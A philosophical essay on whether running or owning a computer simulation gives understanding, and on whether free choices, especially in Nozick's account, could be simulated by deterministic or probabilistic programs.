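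Speed alone makes most simulations impossible to survey. If a computer performs a billion steps in a second, a person reading one step per second would need about 32 years to read them all. *Computer simulations in science and engineering* (2019) gives the example of someone who stops a simulation halfway and looks inside, but can't reconstruct how the program reached this state or predict where it would go next. Humphreys argued in 2004 that opacity can lead to a loss of understanding. In most traditional models, people could divide the route from input to output into steps and check that each was acceptable, both by itself and together with the others.

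Lenhard replies that simulation programs do consist of separate modules, but agrees that scientists no longer accept them step by step. They adjust many parameters together until the program behaves well, then accept it as a whole.

Even so, a computation can be too long to survey without being hard to understand. Nobody could follow every collision in the gas program, but understanding why the pressure rises doesn't require it. No single collision explains the rise, so on the reading in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, most collisions aren't relevant elements. Opacity hinders understanding more when nobody has found a shorter account of the combined effect of the steps.

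Opacity also need not prevent knowledge. *Grounds for trust* (2019) argues that people can be justified in believing a simulation's results if the process behind them is reliable. A sailor can know from a reliable forecast that a storm is coming without understanding why.

Trained neural networks add a further kind of opacity. The person who wrote the gas program decided which number stands for the speed of which molecule, but a neural network's internal numbers come from training on examples, and nobody decides what they stand for. Humphreys calls this representational opacity, a term that *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses. He and Ramón Alvarado pointed out in 2017 that some of a network's representations may not correspond to any familiar concept. In that case, someone who could read every step would still not know what the steps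 were about.

### Control and the feeling of understanding

Lenhard accepts that simulations are opaque but thinks they can still give a kind of understanding. His main example is a 1990 simulation in which the physicist Uzi Landman and colleagues brought a nickel tip close to a sheet of gold. To their amazement, gold atoms jumped across to the tip. When they pulled the tip back, a wire of gold formed, only nanometres wide. The program used well-known laws of atomic physics, but nobody had foreseen the wire, and experimenters confirmed it only some years later. According to Lenhard, the connection between those laws and the wire remained opaque even after the simulation.

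Landman's later work on lubricants shows what one can do with such a program. When long lubricant molecules fill a gap a few nanometres wide between two sliding surfaces, they settle into ordered layers and friction rises. Landman made the simulated gap oscillate slightly. This pushed some of the ordered molecules out and let others in, which broke up the layers and reduced friction. By varying conditions and watching the results, a researcher can get a feeling for how a model behaves without being able to derive that behaviour from the theory. Lenhard calls this pragmatic understanding. It is the ability to predict and control things, and it suits people who want to build devices.

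Kuorikoski warns that simulations may provide only a feeling of understanding. They produce vivid pictures that respond at once to every change, and people who watch and steer them can easily think they understand more than they do. If the program is too complicated to understand, they may only have replaced one thing they don't understand with another. People are poor judges of their understanding even of simple things. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported in 2002 that people rated their understanding of devices such as zips and flush toilets lower after trying to explain step by step how they worked. De Regt also considers the feeling of understanding unreliable.

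One way to separate the feeling of understanding from the ability is to ask someone what-if questions without the simulation in front of them. Landman would probably do well on the lubricant. Ordered layers resist sliding and shaking disturbs the order, so someone who has grasped this can guess that other ways of disturbing the layers would also reduce friction. This is the kind of qualitative reasoning de Regt asks for, so the example supports Lenhard less than it seems to. The gold wire is a clearer case of control without insight. Researchers could find out by trial how the gold would respond to the tip, but at first they had no reason to expect a wire instead of a clean break.

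Whether to call this understanding is partly a matter of words. Lenhard describes simulations as providing a kind of surrogate for understanding in the established sense, and doesn't dispute that explanations from theory are better where they are available. Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (2025), accepts that there is a pragmatic kind of understanding but denies that abilities like prediction and control are enough for it. He also requires skills that people have worked to acquire and can use deliberately. A radiologist who has learned to find tumours in X-rays therefore understands something, even without being able to spell out the method, while someone with normal eyesight doesn't understand anything just by being able to see what is in front of them. On this view, scientists can increase their pragmatic understanding by working with AI systems, but no current or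 near-future AI system has such understanding itself.

That fits Landman, who learned how the model behaved by experimenting with it. It doesn't help someone who only owns a copy of the program, or who types in a question and passes on the answer.

### Simulation in the head

Defenders of the standard have a good reply to much of this. When Boltzmann reasoned about the gas, he presumably imagined particles in a box, sped them up and considered what would happen at the walls. That looks like a rough simulation, run in his head. Chart's theory, on which people understand the world by simulating it with mental models, already treats such reasoning as simulation.

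Some critics of the simulation standard come close to agreeing with it. In *Kelvin's dictum revived*, de Regt argues that mental models of mechanisms provide understanding because they let someone see how a system produces its behaviour, and that computer models can help with this reasoning. Newman holds that we understand a phenomenon by building a mental model with the right causal and logical properties.

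The what-if account is also compatible with the simulation standard, provided the simulation matches the mechanism closely enough. The owner of the gas program can shrink the box, just as the owner of the gravity program could move the Moon. The flagpole program that works backwards from shadows fails because it doesn't match the mechanism.

Qualitative reasoning doesn't have to stay in the head. The gas example needs only a few rules:

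```
hotter gas             →  faster molecules
faster molecules       →  harder impacts, more frequent impacts
larger box             →  less frequent impacts
harder impacts         →  higher pressure
more frequent impacts  →  higher pressure
less frequent impacts  →  lower pressure
```

A computer can follow these arrows as easily as a person can. If we tell it that the gas gets hotter, it will conclude that the pressure rises. If we add that the box gets larger, it will find arrows leading both ways and be unable to tell whether the pressure rises or falls. A person who reasons without numbers gets stuck at the same point, and both need the equation, which shows that the pressure rises if c² grows by a larger factor than V. AI researchers developed programs like this in the 1980s and called the subject qualitative physics. So reasoning without exact calculation can still be computation.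 This repairs a weak point in the general argument for the standard, which depends on the assumption that people who understand a process can write down what they know as exact instructions. The instructions can be exact even when the conclusions are only "higher" or "lower".

Not all qualitative insight works like this. Someone who knows that energy is conserved can see, without imagining the ball's path, that a ball released from rest inside a bowl of any shape will never roll higher than its starting point. De Regt and colleagues count symmetries and conservation laws among the tools that make theories in physics intelligible. Each run of a simulation would follow one ball in one bowl, and no number of runs would establish the general result. Still, the example is consistent with the standard, because a program for the rolling ball exists and the person who has the insight could probably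 write one.

The reply from mental simulation therefore removes much of the dispute, but mostly by bringing the defenders closer to their critics. Both sides can agree that understanding a process involves being able to work out what would happen under various conditions, and that owning a program isn't enough, since the standard never implied that it was. The critics add that the person must be able to work out much of this themselves. This favours the grasp reading of the standard, which requires people to know how the program works and why its parts are there.

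The words "on a computer" are harder to defend. Boltzmann, like Newton, had no program in the ordinary sense, so he is another apparent counterexample to the possession reading. If a defender replies that the picture in his head was the program, then the standard requires little more than an ability to work out what would happen, and de Regt and Woodward would accept that requirement without mentioning computers. The existence reading, which is mostly all that Epstein and Chaitin need, is easier to defend, because a computer could follow any rules of reasoning that people can state.

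But people can't always state the rules. Suppose we know that Steve wants a banana, and believes that there are none at home and some at the grocery shop. We can explain why he has just gone out and predict where he is heading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* describes a theory that we do this by imagining ourselves in his position and using our own mind as a model of his, without needing to know how either mind works. If that is right, we can simulate Steve in our heads long before anyone can write a program that does the same. Whether such a program is possible depends on whether a computer could do what Steve does when he decides.

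## Nozick's worry about free choice

Steve's trip to the shop is an easy case because all his reasons point the same way. Nozick, in *Philosophical Explanations*, was more interested in cases where someone has reasons for different actions. Suppose a company abroad offers Steve an interesting job with good pay, but his father is ill and would be alone if Steve left. Steve thinks about it for a week and decides to go. Nozick wanted to know what sort of process such a decision could be if it is free.

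### Neither determined nor random

Philosophers often discuss free will because they want to know whether we may punish people or hold them responsible. Nozick considered that a side issue, though an important one. He wanted to describe a way of acting that doesn't diminish us. Lacey (2001) writes in *Metaphysics III* that Nozick treats free will less as a condition of responsibility than as something valuable in itself.

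Determinism, the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, seems to threaten this value. If determinism is true, the causes of Steve's decision go back to before he was born, and he only passes on their effects. Nozick therefore thought that determined actions lack *originative value*. *Nozick's Philosophical Explanations* (Harvard University, 2019), a handout by the philosopher Selim Berker for a course on the book, defines this as the value something has because of the new value it introduces into the world. Berker doesn't see why a determined action couldn't have it. A symphony seems to add something to the world even if its composer couldn't have written a different one.

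But being undetermined isn't enough to make a choice free. Nothing determines when a uranium atom will decay, yet nobody gives the atom credit for its timing. If Steve's decision were like that, he would still be only what Nozick called "a place where things happen". Someone who denies determinism must therefore say what else a free choice has. Nozick also worried that this extra ingredient might be enough to make a choice free by itself and be compatible with determinism, which would make indeterminism unnecessary.

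He would still have preferred an account of libertarian free will, the view that we sometimes choose freely and that such choices are not determined by earlier events. He tries to construct one in the first part of his chapter on free will. In the second part, he offers a "second best" for people whose actions are determined. Its main idea is that an action can track what is right, which means roughly that the person would not do it if it weren't permitted and would do it if it were mandatory. Someone can meet both conditions even if every step is determined, and a program presumably could too, so such actions pose no special problem for the simulation standard. But Nozick concluded that tracking was "something we might be happy to have, but not free will", as the Harvard University handout quotes him. His worry about simulation therefore concerns the account in the first part.

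### A decision that assigns weights

On a common picture of decisions, each reason has a certain weight and we do whatever the weightier reasons favour. A program for this is short:

```
add up the weights of the reasons for going
add up the weights of the reasons for staying
do whichever has the larger total
```

If the work has a weight of 6, the pay 3 and his father's illness 8, the reasons to go outweigh the reason to stay by 9 to 8, so Steve goes. Deciding is then like weighing fruit, because the weights exist before he compares them.

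Nozick thought that some decisions feel different. The reasons come without precise weights, and the process of deciding "not only weighs reasons, it (also) weights them". While Steve thinks about the job, he may be settling what sort of life he wants or what sort of son he wants to be. The reasons for going only have to come to outweigh the reasons for staying, even if he never puts numbers on them.

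Steve's upbringing and society may determine whether his father's illness counts as a reason for him at all. Nozick compares this with art, where not every style is available to every artist in every period, but artists still make creative choices within a style. Psychologists and social scientists could explain why Steve has his reasons, but not always why he gives them the weights he does.

Nozick then distinguishes causing from determining. Once Steve has decided to go, we can say the attractions of the job caused him to. If he had decided to stay, we would say concern for his father caused him to. His action has a cause in either case, but it isn't causally determined, because he could decide differently if we replayed the history of the world up to that moment.

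Some philosophers reject this distinction because they hold that one event can cause another only in accordance with a general law, so that the same conditions would always have the same result. Nozick answers that to cause something is, at root, to produce it or make it happen, and that bringing in laws requires a further metaphysical thesis. Ordinary speech supports him, since we say that a radioactive rock caused a Geiger counter to click even though the counter might have stayed silent in exactly the same conditions.

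The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* lists Nozick's account among those that place the indeterminism in the free action itself. Other accounts place it earlier. Alfred Mele, for example, has proposed that it may be undetermined which thoughts come to mind while we deliberate, even if our final judgement determines what we decide. If those thoughts came to mind with definite probabilities, a probabilistic machine could imitate the whole process by selecting them at random with those probabilities and then following rules. Nozick's account is harder to program because it leaves the decision itself open.

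The weights Steve assigns carry over to his later decisions. Nozick compares them to legal precedents, which a later court can overturn if it has a reason to. If a year later someone offers Steve a job even further away, he starts from the weights he set the first time.

Nozick can also use precedents to answer people who say that we always act on our strongest motive. That claim is empty if the only evidence of a motive's strength is that someone acted on it, so its defenders need a separate test of strength. Suppose a psychologist asks Steve in January to choose between an imaginary career and an imaginary family, and his answer predicts what he does in June. On Nozick's account, Steve may have formed the preference by answering her question and kept it until June, so she may not have measured a preference he already had.

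The three-line program could therefore simulate many of Steve's later decisions by using the weights he has already set, but not the decision that set them, because there would be no weights to enter. Even following a precedent may not be routine. Nozick wonders whether there is always some reason to re-examine a precedent, with a weight that isn't settled until Steve decides to follow the precedent after all.

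### Choices without probabilities

Nozick compares a decision to a measurement in quantum mechanics, as the mathematician John von Neumann described it. Before the measurement, a quantum system is in a superposition, a kind of mixture of several possible states. The measurement reduces the superposition to one of those states, and nobody can predict which. Before Steve decides, he is in a superposition of weights, and his decision reduces it to one set of weights. Nozick uses the comparison to show that his picture of decisions is coherent, not to argue that quantum mechanics proves we have free will or even leaves room for it.

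The comparison fails over probabilities, which matter most for simulation. Quantum theory gives every possible result of a measurement a definite probability, so a probabilistic machine can reproduce the statistics. If decisions worked this way, Steve would be no better off than the uranium atom. Nozick therefore denies that they do, writing that for free decisions "there are not fixed factual probabilities for each action" (p. 302, quoted in the Harvard University handout).

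Nozick claims that a free choice has no definite probability, which is a stronger claim than that nobody knows the probability. A bent coin, by contrast, has a definite chance of landing heads even if nobody has ever tossed it. Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* explores a related idea in physics, a kind of unpredictability that isn't merely probabilistic.

Imagined replays can illustrate the claim. If an atom has an even chance of decaying within the next hour and we could replay that hour 1,000 times, it would decay in about 500 of the replays, and with more replays the share would settle closer to a half. Now suppose that in replays of Steve's decision he goes once, then stays twice, then goes four times, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. The share of replays in which he goes is 1/3 after three replays, 5/7 after seven, 1/3 after fifteen and 21/31 after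 thirty-one. It keeps swinging between a third and roughly two thirds, so no single probability describes the series. This series still follows a simple rule that a program could use to print it, so Nozick would also have to say that Steve's decisions follow no such rule.

Even if a decision isn't random, it may still be arbitrary. Nozick tries to answer this worry with *self-subsuming* decisions, which adopt a general principle that supports both the action and the adoption of the principle. Suppose Steve adopts the principle that he should always do what is best. If adopting this principle is the best thing to do, then the principle supports his decision to adopt it. Steve assigns the weights because of weights "that come into effect in the very act of bestowal", as Nozick is quoted in the Harvard University handout.

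But conflicting decisions can support themselves in the same way. Steve can justify putting his career first by saying that this principle will help his career, or putting his family first by saying that this one will help his family. Each principle gives him a reason to adopt it only once he has adopted it, so neither explains why he went instead of staying. Many choices also involve no such principle.

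Nozick also suggests that people would be unlikely to keep to the weights they had assigned if the assignment had been random. But keeping to a choice is weak evidence that it wasn't random, since students who pick a seat at random on the first day of a course often keep it until the last day.

### The argument from the simulation standard

Nozick asks how else we can understand the making of free choices, "if not simulation by a Turing machine". He answers: "By making them, perhaps." In the passage, which *From the late Robert Nozick* reproduces, simulation is the method that any alternative has to replace. The question doesn't commit Nozick to the simulation standard, however, since he immediately suggests an alternative. We can reconstruct the worry behind it as follows:

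1. We understand a process only if a Turing machine or a probabilistic machine can simulate it.
2. If a Turing machine can simulate a process, the outcome follows from the starting conditions by fixed rules.
3. If a probabilistic machine can simulate a process, the possible outcomes have definite probabilities.
4. The outcome of a free choice doesn't follow from earlier conditions by fixed rules, and the possible outcomes don't have definite probabilities.
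5. Therefore, neither kind of machine can simulate a free choice.
6. Therefore, we don't understand free choices.

The first premise is the simulation standard, widened to allow coin tosses. The fourth comes from Nozick's account of free decisions. The second and third assume that a simulation has to reproduce the possibilities as well as the actual outcome. A program that prints "go" doesn't meet this requirement, because it matches what Steve did but doesn't reproduce the fact that he could have stayed.

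The conclusion is only about what we understand. Even if the argument is sound, people may make free choices all the time without being able to understand how.

The fourth premise is also why coin tosses don't help. Suppose a programmer tries to complete the three-line program by adding a line that tosses a coin and gives the job the greater weight if it lands heads. She then has to choose the coin's bias. If she were simulating an atom's decay, she could look up the half-life. But Steve's choice has no probabilities for her program to match, so a 70% chance of heads is no more accurate than 50% or 10%, even if the program happens to print "go".

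She might try to avoid choosing a bias by letting a first coin select the bias of a second. Say the first coin is fair, and the second lands heads 20% of the time if the first lands heads and 80% of the time if it lands tails. The overall chance that the second coin lands heads is then

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5

so the program is equivalent to one that tosses a single fair coin. Adding more coins only produces another definite probability.

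Free choice is also difficult for people who think that understanding means being able to answer what-if questions. Nozick's account lets us answer one such question, since it implies that if Steve had decided to stay, concern for his father would have been the cause. But we might also ask whether Steve would have gone if the pay had been a tenth lower. If he would have had to weigh his reasons again, the account gives us no answer, not even a probability. So replacing the simulation standard with the what-if account would not be enough to make free choices intelligible.

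### Understanding free choice by choosing

Nozick's suggestion that we understand free choices by making them lets him reinterpret an old argument. Some theorists have defended free will by pointing to our own choices. Someone might raise an arm, for instance, and say that they could have left it down. This proves little, because a determinist can reply that both the movement and the feeling of having an alternative were determined. But pointing can also explain what something is, as when a parent teaches a child the word "red" by pointing at a tomato. Nozick suggests that these theorists were perhaps giving an *ostensive* explanation of this kind, which shows that the idea of free choice makes sense without proving that anyone chooses freely.

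This would require what philosophers call knowledge by acquaintance, which comes from direct awareness of a thing rather than from a description of it. Someone who has eaten a pineapple knows its taste in this way. Nozick would need such knowledge to cover only ourselves and one way of acting.

He raises two difficulties. The first is that, according to some people, we know a thing only to the extent that we know the laws it obeys. On this view, if Steve's decision obeys neither a deterministic nor a statistical law, there is nothing about it to know. The view is close to the simulation standard, because laws that fix outcomes or their probabilities are much of what a programmer needs to write a simulation. Nozick's proposal will therefore appeal mainly to people who already doubt the standard.

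Even people who reject that view face the second difficulty. Nozick writes that it is unclear what knowledge by self-acquaintance would be. Steve knows what it was like to hesitate and then decide, but it might have felt the same if he had slowly discovered weights that his reasons already had. After saying that we assign the weights, Nozick himself adds, "At least, so it sometimes feels." The feeling that we understand our own choices is not strong evidence that we do, just as it isn't with zips and flush toilets.

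The ostensive reading requires less of acquaintance, since Steve would only have to learn what "free choice" means. But explaining a term by pointing requires a real example. Someone who points at pyrite, a mineral that looks like gold, to teach the word "gold" has not given an example of gold. Likewise, if Steve's decision was determined, his experience doesn't give him an example of free choice. He can't find out whether it was determined by examining the experience more closely, because a determined decision might feel the same.

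### What causes the decision?

Nozick was dissatisfied with his own account. The Harvard University handout quotes his "worries about terming this bestowal nonarbitrary and nonrandom" on the grounds that it is self-subsuming and reflexive, meaning that the weights take effect in the act that assigns them. He warned readers that the chapter's first two parts contained more "thrashing about" than any other chapter. Lacey reports that critics tend to play down the chapter, mainly because its treatment of free will is inconclusive, but replies that asking the right questions can also be good philosophy.

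Berker's more basic objection is that it is hard even to understand what the account says. Nozick writes that a person who does A for certain reasons "was caused to do act A by (accepting)" those reasons. In the Harvard University handout, Berker asks whether the cause is the reasons themselves or the person's acceptance of them.

Suppose first that the reasons themselves cause the decision. Reasons of this kind are facts, such as that Steve's father would be alone or that Steve once promised to stay. Berker finds it unclear how such facts could cause an action. False beliefs raise another problem. If Steve had stayed at home because he believed his father was ill, but his father had already recovered, there would have been no illness to cause the decision. Decisions based on false beliefs could then never be free, which is hard to accept because people often seem to choose freely on bad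 information.

Now suppose that the cause is Steve's acceptance of the reasons. If nothing caused him to accept them, the account contains an uncaused event after all and is more mysterious than it seemed. If something did, Nozick has to explain how Steve's acceptance could be caused without being determined. He could say that Steve had reasons for weighting his reasons as he did, but then Steve would also need reasons for weighting those reasons, and so on without end. Berker allows that self-subsuming decisions might stop this regress, but Nozick himself doubts whether such decisions escape arbitrariness.

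A programmer would face the same problem. The line of code that sets the weights can't look them up, because they don't exist yet. It can't calculate them by a rule, because then they would be determined, or toss a coin for them, because then they would be random. Nozick doesn't say what the code should do instead. Perhaps free choice is a definite process that no program can carry out, or perhaps nobody has yet described it well enough for a programmer to know what to write.

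## Whether a free choice could be simulated

Other accounts of free choice give more detail that a programmer could use than Nozick's does. Most describe something that a program could carry out, though some of these programs would need a source of randomness. The main exceptions are accounts on which the person choosing is a cause in their own right, over and above anything that happens in them.

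### Free will in a deterministic program

Compatibilism is the view that a choice can be both free and causally determined. If it is true, free choices pose no special problem for the simulation standard. The computer scientist John McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, offers a compatibilist account that is simple enough to program. A person or machine first works out which actions are available and what would result from each, then does the one with the result it prefers. For two actions a1 and a2 in a situation s, the second part is:

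```
Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) =
    if Prefers(actor, Result(a1, s), Result(a2, s)) then a1 else a2
```

In McCarthy's example, greedy John can choose between an action that would leave him with two million dollars and one that would leave him with one million. He always prefers more money, so he chooses the first. But he decides by working out where both actions lead, so the second action is a real part of the process even though he was never going to do it.

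An earlier essay by McCarthy (2000) opens with the words "I can, but I won't" and shows how they can be true of a deterministic machine. Suppose one part of the machine sends numbers to a counter, which starts at 0 and adds up what it receives. The part's rule makes it send a 2 first, so the counter goes from 0 to 2 and never shows 1. If the part had sent a 1 instead, the counter would have shown 1. McCarthy concludes that the part *can* bring the counter to 1 but won't. To find out what a part can do, we imagine replacing its output with any other while leaving the rest of the machine alone. This is an intervention in Woodward's sense. Steve can stay with his father in the same sense as the part can bring the counter to 1, because he would stay if he gave the company a different answer, even if earlier events determine that he won't give it.

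Whether a system has free will in McCarthy's sense depends on how it works as well as on what it does. The usual program for noughts and crosses compares the moves open to it. Another program could make exactly the same moves by looking up each position in a table, but McCarthy denies that this one has free will. On this account, a simulation of free choice needs mechanism match. He suggests a test that could show whether an ape is comparing its options or using a memorised table. The ape moves a lever that drops a prize to the left or right, and the prize then bounces off six baffles towards the ape or a rival. Each baffle can be set one of two ways, which gives 64 settings. If an ape trained on 32 of them does well on the other 32 without further trial and error, it is probably following the bounces in its head, since a memorised table wouldn't cover them.

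McCarthy thinks that a car has no free will, a chess program a little and a person a lot. He leaves out praise and blame, which he considers a more advanced matter. A libertarian would say he also leaves out what matters most, the ability to choose differently in the same situation. With the same preferences and options, greedy John takes the two million every time, even though he "can" choose otherwise in McCarthy's sense.

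### Chance during deliberation

A libertarian needs some step that earlier events don't determine. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want* (1978) puts that step at the start of deliberation. Something in us generates considerations, partly at random, and we then select among them and reason from them to a decision. He thought it would be insane to want the undetermined step at the very end, where a coin toss could overturn a decision after all the reasoning was over. His example is Jones, who has to choose between jobs at Swarthmore and the University of Chicago. Six considerations occur to her and she accepts Swarthmore by phone. A seventh then occurs to her, and she realises that it would have led her to choose Chicago. Nobody could have predicted which considerations would come to mind in time, but either decision would have made sense afterwards.

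Steve's decision about the job abroad can illustrate the two stages. As before, the work has a weight of 6, the pay 3 and his father's illness 8. Suppose two further thoughts may or may not occur to him during the week:

```
with probability 0.5, add "my aunt could move in with him" (go, 2)
with probability 0.4, add "I would miss my friends" (stay, 2)
add up the weights on each side
do whichever has the larger total
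```

There are four possible weeks:

| Thoughts that occur to Steve | Probability | Go | Stay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 9 | 8 | goes |
| aunt only | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 11 | 8 | goes |
| friends only | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 9 | 10 | stays |
| both | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 11 | 10 | goes |

Steve therefore goes with probability 0.8, and a probabilistic machine can simulate him exactly. Dennett sees several advantages in such a model. A moral education can make some thoughts more likely without settling what a person will do. People also have a better claim to have authored their decisions, since inventing something often means recognising what is valuable among ideas that turn up by chance. He compares deciding in this way to finding a proof in geometry rather than doing a long division.

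A libertarian will still find something missing, because Steve doesn't control whether his friends come to mind, and once he has had his thoughts, the totals determine whether he stays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a principle that many arguments against compatibilism use: if it isn't up to me whether something happens, and it isn't up to me that my action follows if it does, then the action isn't up to me. That principle implies that it isn't up to Steve whether he stays. A libertarian who accepts the two-stage model therefore has to give up the principle, and with it a good reason for rejecting compatibilism.

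Dennett also concedes that the model doesn't need real randomness. It would work just as well if Steve's thoughts came from a fixed formula, like a computer's "random" numbers, or depended on what he had for breakfast.

The philosopher Robert Kane puts the chance closer to the decision. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's description, someone torn between duty and temptation makes two efforts of will at once, one towards each choice, and neither effort has a definite strength. Whichever succeeds, the person has done something they were trying to do. Kane compares this to a man hitting a glass tabletop to break it. The man may well be responsible for the damage even if it was undetermined whether the glass would break. But he breaks it freely only if he freely tried to, so Kane also has to explain what makes the efforts free. He appeals partly to the person's earlier free choices,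 which doesn't explain what made the first ones free. It is also odd to try to make two choices that exclude each other. None of this makes Kane's account hard to program, because he likens the efforts to a particle that may or may not pass through a barrier, and quantum mechanics gives such events definite probabilities.

McCall and Lowe (2005), in *Indeterminist Free Will*, place indeterminism throughout deliberation. They agree with Nozick that reasons don't come with weights, but object that he has people assign the weights only at the moment of decision, which is too late for the weights to explain it. In an example they borrow from Kane, Jane assigns and revises her weights while choosing between a holiday in Hawaii and one in Colorado. She leans towards Hawaii because she prefers surfing to rafting, then towards Colorado when she sees a photograph of the Grand Canyon, then back when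 she learns what a riding holiday costs. The probabilities of the two decisions change smoothly with her weights until one reaches 1 and the other 0. If God replayed her deliberation 1,000 times, she might choose Hawaii in 452 replays and Colorado in 548. McCall and Lowe deny that any of these decisions would be due to chance, because Jane could justify every step.

They also insist that nobody can build such a process by adding separate random events to a deterministic one. A programmer would have to do roughly that, moving through Jane's week in short steps and shifting her weights a little at each step. But weather programs also simulate the weather in steps, even though the air moves continuously. As long as Jane's decisions have probabilities, a program can approximate them as closely as we like.

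The replays also raise a difficulty for McCall and Lowe. Jane has good reasons in all 1,000 of them. Her reasons therefore explain why choosing Hawaii made sense, but not why she chose Hawaii this time instead of Colorado.

### The agent as a cause

Some libertarians conclude that the person, rather than reasons or chance, must settle a choice. On *agent-causal* theories, Steve himself causes his free decision, rather than an event such as his remembering his friends. Thomas Reid held a view of this kind in the eighteenth century, and Roderick Chisholm revived it in the twentieth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their main reason is that if Steve's thoughts cause his decision, it is hard to see how it becomes any more up to him when they cause it with a probability of 0.8 instead of 1. If Steve himself were the cause, he would literally be the origin of the decision,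 and nothing else would determine that he causes it.

A program cannot include such a cause. The machine's state and rules determine each step or the probabilities of a random one, so a programmer can only put a random draw where the theory puts Steve. Whether the result still counts as a simulation depends on the version of the theory. In Randolph Clarke's version, Steve's reasons give each open decision some probability, but no decision occurs unless Steve causes it. If those probabilities are definite, the program could produce "go" and "stay" as often as Steve would choose them, so it would have output match without mechanism match. Derk Pereboom argues that agent causes would have to be free of all laws of nature, presumably including statistical ones. If so, the program could not achieve even output match.

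Many philosophers doubt that the idea of an agent cause makes sense. Most take "water dissolves sugar" to be shorthand for events involving the water. Some defenders answer that things, not events, are the basic causes throughout nature. That makes agent causes less strange but also less special, since an electron would then be the undetermined origin of what it does too.

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen, himself a libertarian, raises a further objection. Alice is deciding whether to lie or tell the truth, and nothing determines which she will do. God repeatedly winds the universe back to just before her decision and lets it run again. In the passage that *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* quotes, after 1,001 runs she has told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times. Anyone watching would become convinced that the next result was a matter of chance. Later replays can't affect the first decision,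 so it was a matter of chance too. Speaks (2009), in *van Inwagen's criticism of agent-causal theories*, shows why agent causation doesn't block the argument. If Alice decides by causing one of two events in her brain, one of which leads to lying and the other to telling the truth, the replays will contain a mixture of these events, and which comes next will seem just as random. Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, raises the related challenge that libertarians can't plausibly say how an undetermined choice differs from an openly randomised outcome.

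Pruss (2022) replies that the mixture isn't evidence against Alice's control. He argues that any other outcome of the replays would either count against her control or be neutral. A mixed result can't also count against it, because no test can have only results that lower the probability of what it tests. This is correct if the replays are evidence. But van Inwagen can also use them just to illustrate what "undetermined" means. The problem is then that nothing about Alice before the decision explains why she lies in some runs and not in others. An agent-causal theorist will say that the difference lies in how she exercised her free will. That may be true, but it names the difference without describing it any further.

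Nozick could object that the share of lies in van Inwagen's story approaches a fixed value, as it would with a coin, whereas free choices have no fixed probabilities. This objection removes the resemblance to a coin, but it doesn't answer Speaks's version of the argument, which requires only that some replays go one way and some the other.

### Turing's roulette wheel

In a 1951 radio talk quoted by Proudfoot, Turing said that behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, while a programmed computer's behaviour is completely determined. He suggested that the feeling of free will may be an illusion, or that we may have free will although our behaviour can't reveal it. Either way, a machine that imitates a brain must appear to have free will. A programmer could make its behaviour depend on a roulette wheel or a supply of radium, but Turing added that this was "not really even necessary".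 A machine that takes its choices from the digits of π looks random to anyone who doesn't know how it works.

Turing didn't think that randomness amounted to freedom. In 1950 he had mentioned that people sometimes say a computer with a random element has free will, "though I would not use this phrase myself". His own view of free will is less clear. In an early unpublished essay he wrote of a will that can determine what atoms do in part of the brain, and some readers think he continued to look for free will in indeterminism. Proudfoot argues that he later came to treat free will somewhat like colour, as something that depends partly on how suitable observers respond. On that reading, a machine that keeps surprising its teacher could be free even if its program determines everything it does. Proudfoot's reading fits the remark about π better than the indeterminist one, because a deterministic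 machine could not be free if freedom required indeterminism.

### Unpredictable programs

Surprise is weak evidence that a process can't be simulated, because computer programs often surprise people. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, proves that some of this unpredictability is unavoidable. He defines a decider as anything that takes in information, processes it and makes a decision. He assumes that a Turing machine can simulate deciders, since it can simulate the known laws of physics.

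Suppose that every decider must answer yes or no within a certain number of steps, and that a program called Oracle can always work out a decider's answer within the same limit. We could then write a decider called Contrary, which runs Oracle to predict its own answer and then gives the opposite one, so Oracle is wrong about Contrary. Any method that correctly predicts every decider must therefore sometimes take more steps than the decider does. Without a time limit the result is stronger, because Turing's result about which machines stop implies that no program can tell in every case whether a decider will reach a decision at all.

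Lloyd thinks we feel free because we usually can't know what we will decide until we have deliberated, which would be true even in a completely deterministic world. He proposes a test in which a person or machine answers four questions about itself: whether it is a decider, whether it decides by a process that a computer could simulate, whether it can at least partly model its own behaviour and that of others, and whether it can predict its own decisions. Anything that honestly answers yes to the first three and no to the last is likely to believe that it has free will. A thermostat is too simple to meet these criteria, but Lloyd thinks a phone's operating system does.

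Lloyd's theorem is narrower than his summary of it, that nobody can short-cut a decision. It rules out only a shortcut that works for every decider, so it is weaker than computational irreducibility, which concerns a particular process. Many decisions are easy to predict. Lloyd used to study the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, while his wife knew he would order the half plate of chile rellenos. The theorem is also about the number of steps, not the time they take, so a much faster computer could simulate Steve and print his decision before he makes it. Every decider in the proof is a program, so even if Steve can't foresee his own choice, that is no reason to think a computer couldn't simulate it.

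### Knightian freedom

Aaronson looks for a kind of unpredictability that would matter more. He divides free will into two ideas, that a choice is not determined from outside and that it is "willed by you". He leaves the second outside science, because a sceptic could always say that someone or something else really made the choice. He turns the first into a physical property. A system has *Knightian freedom* if no outside observer could predict its behaviour, or even calculate reliable probabilities for it, from anything they could learn without destroying the system. The name comes from the economist Frank Knight, who wrote in the 1920s about uncertainty that nobody can quantify.

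Aaronson argues that an event can be undetermined without coming from a process with knowable probabilities. He uses this distinction against the old argument that every event is either determined or random, so no event can be free. For example, almost everyone would agree that the last digit of the Dow Jones average three weeks from now has a 50% chance of being even, but people don't agree on the probability that we will contact extraterrestrials within 500 years. Similarly, a program that fails only when its random number generator returns 3456 will rarely fail. But if it fails only when the user types 3456, the programmer can't say how often that will happen, because 3456 may be the one number this user cares about.

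He agrees with van Inwagen that chance alone isn't freedom. If a robot used radioactive decay to make its choices and someone replaced the radioactive material with a simulation of it, nobody would think the robot had lost its free will.

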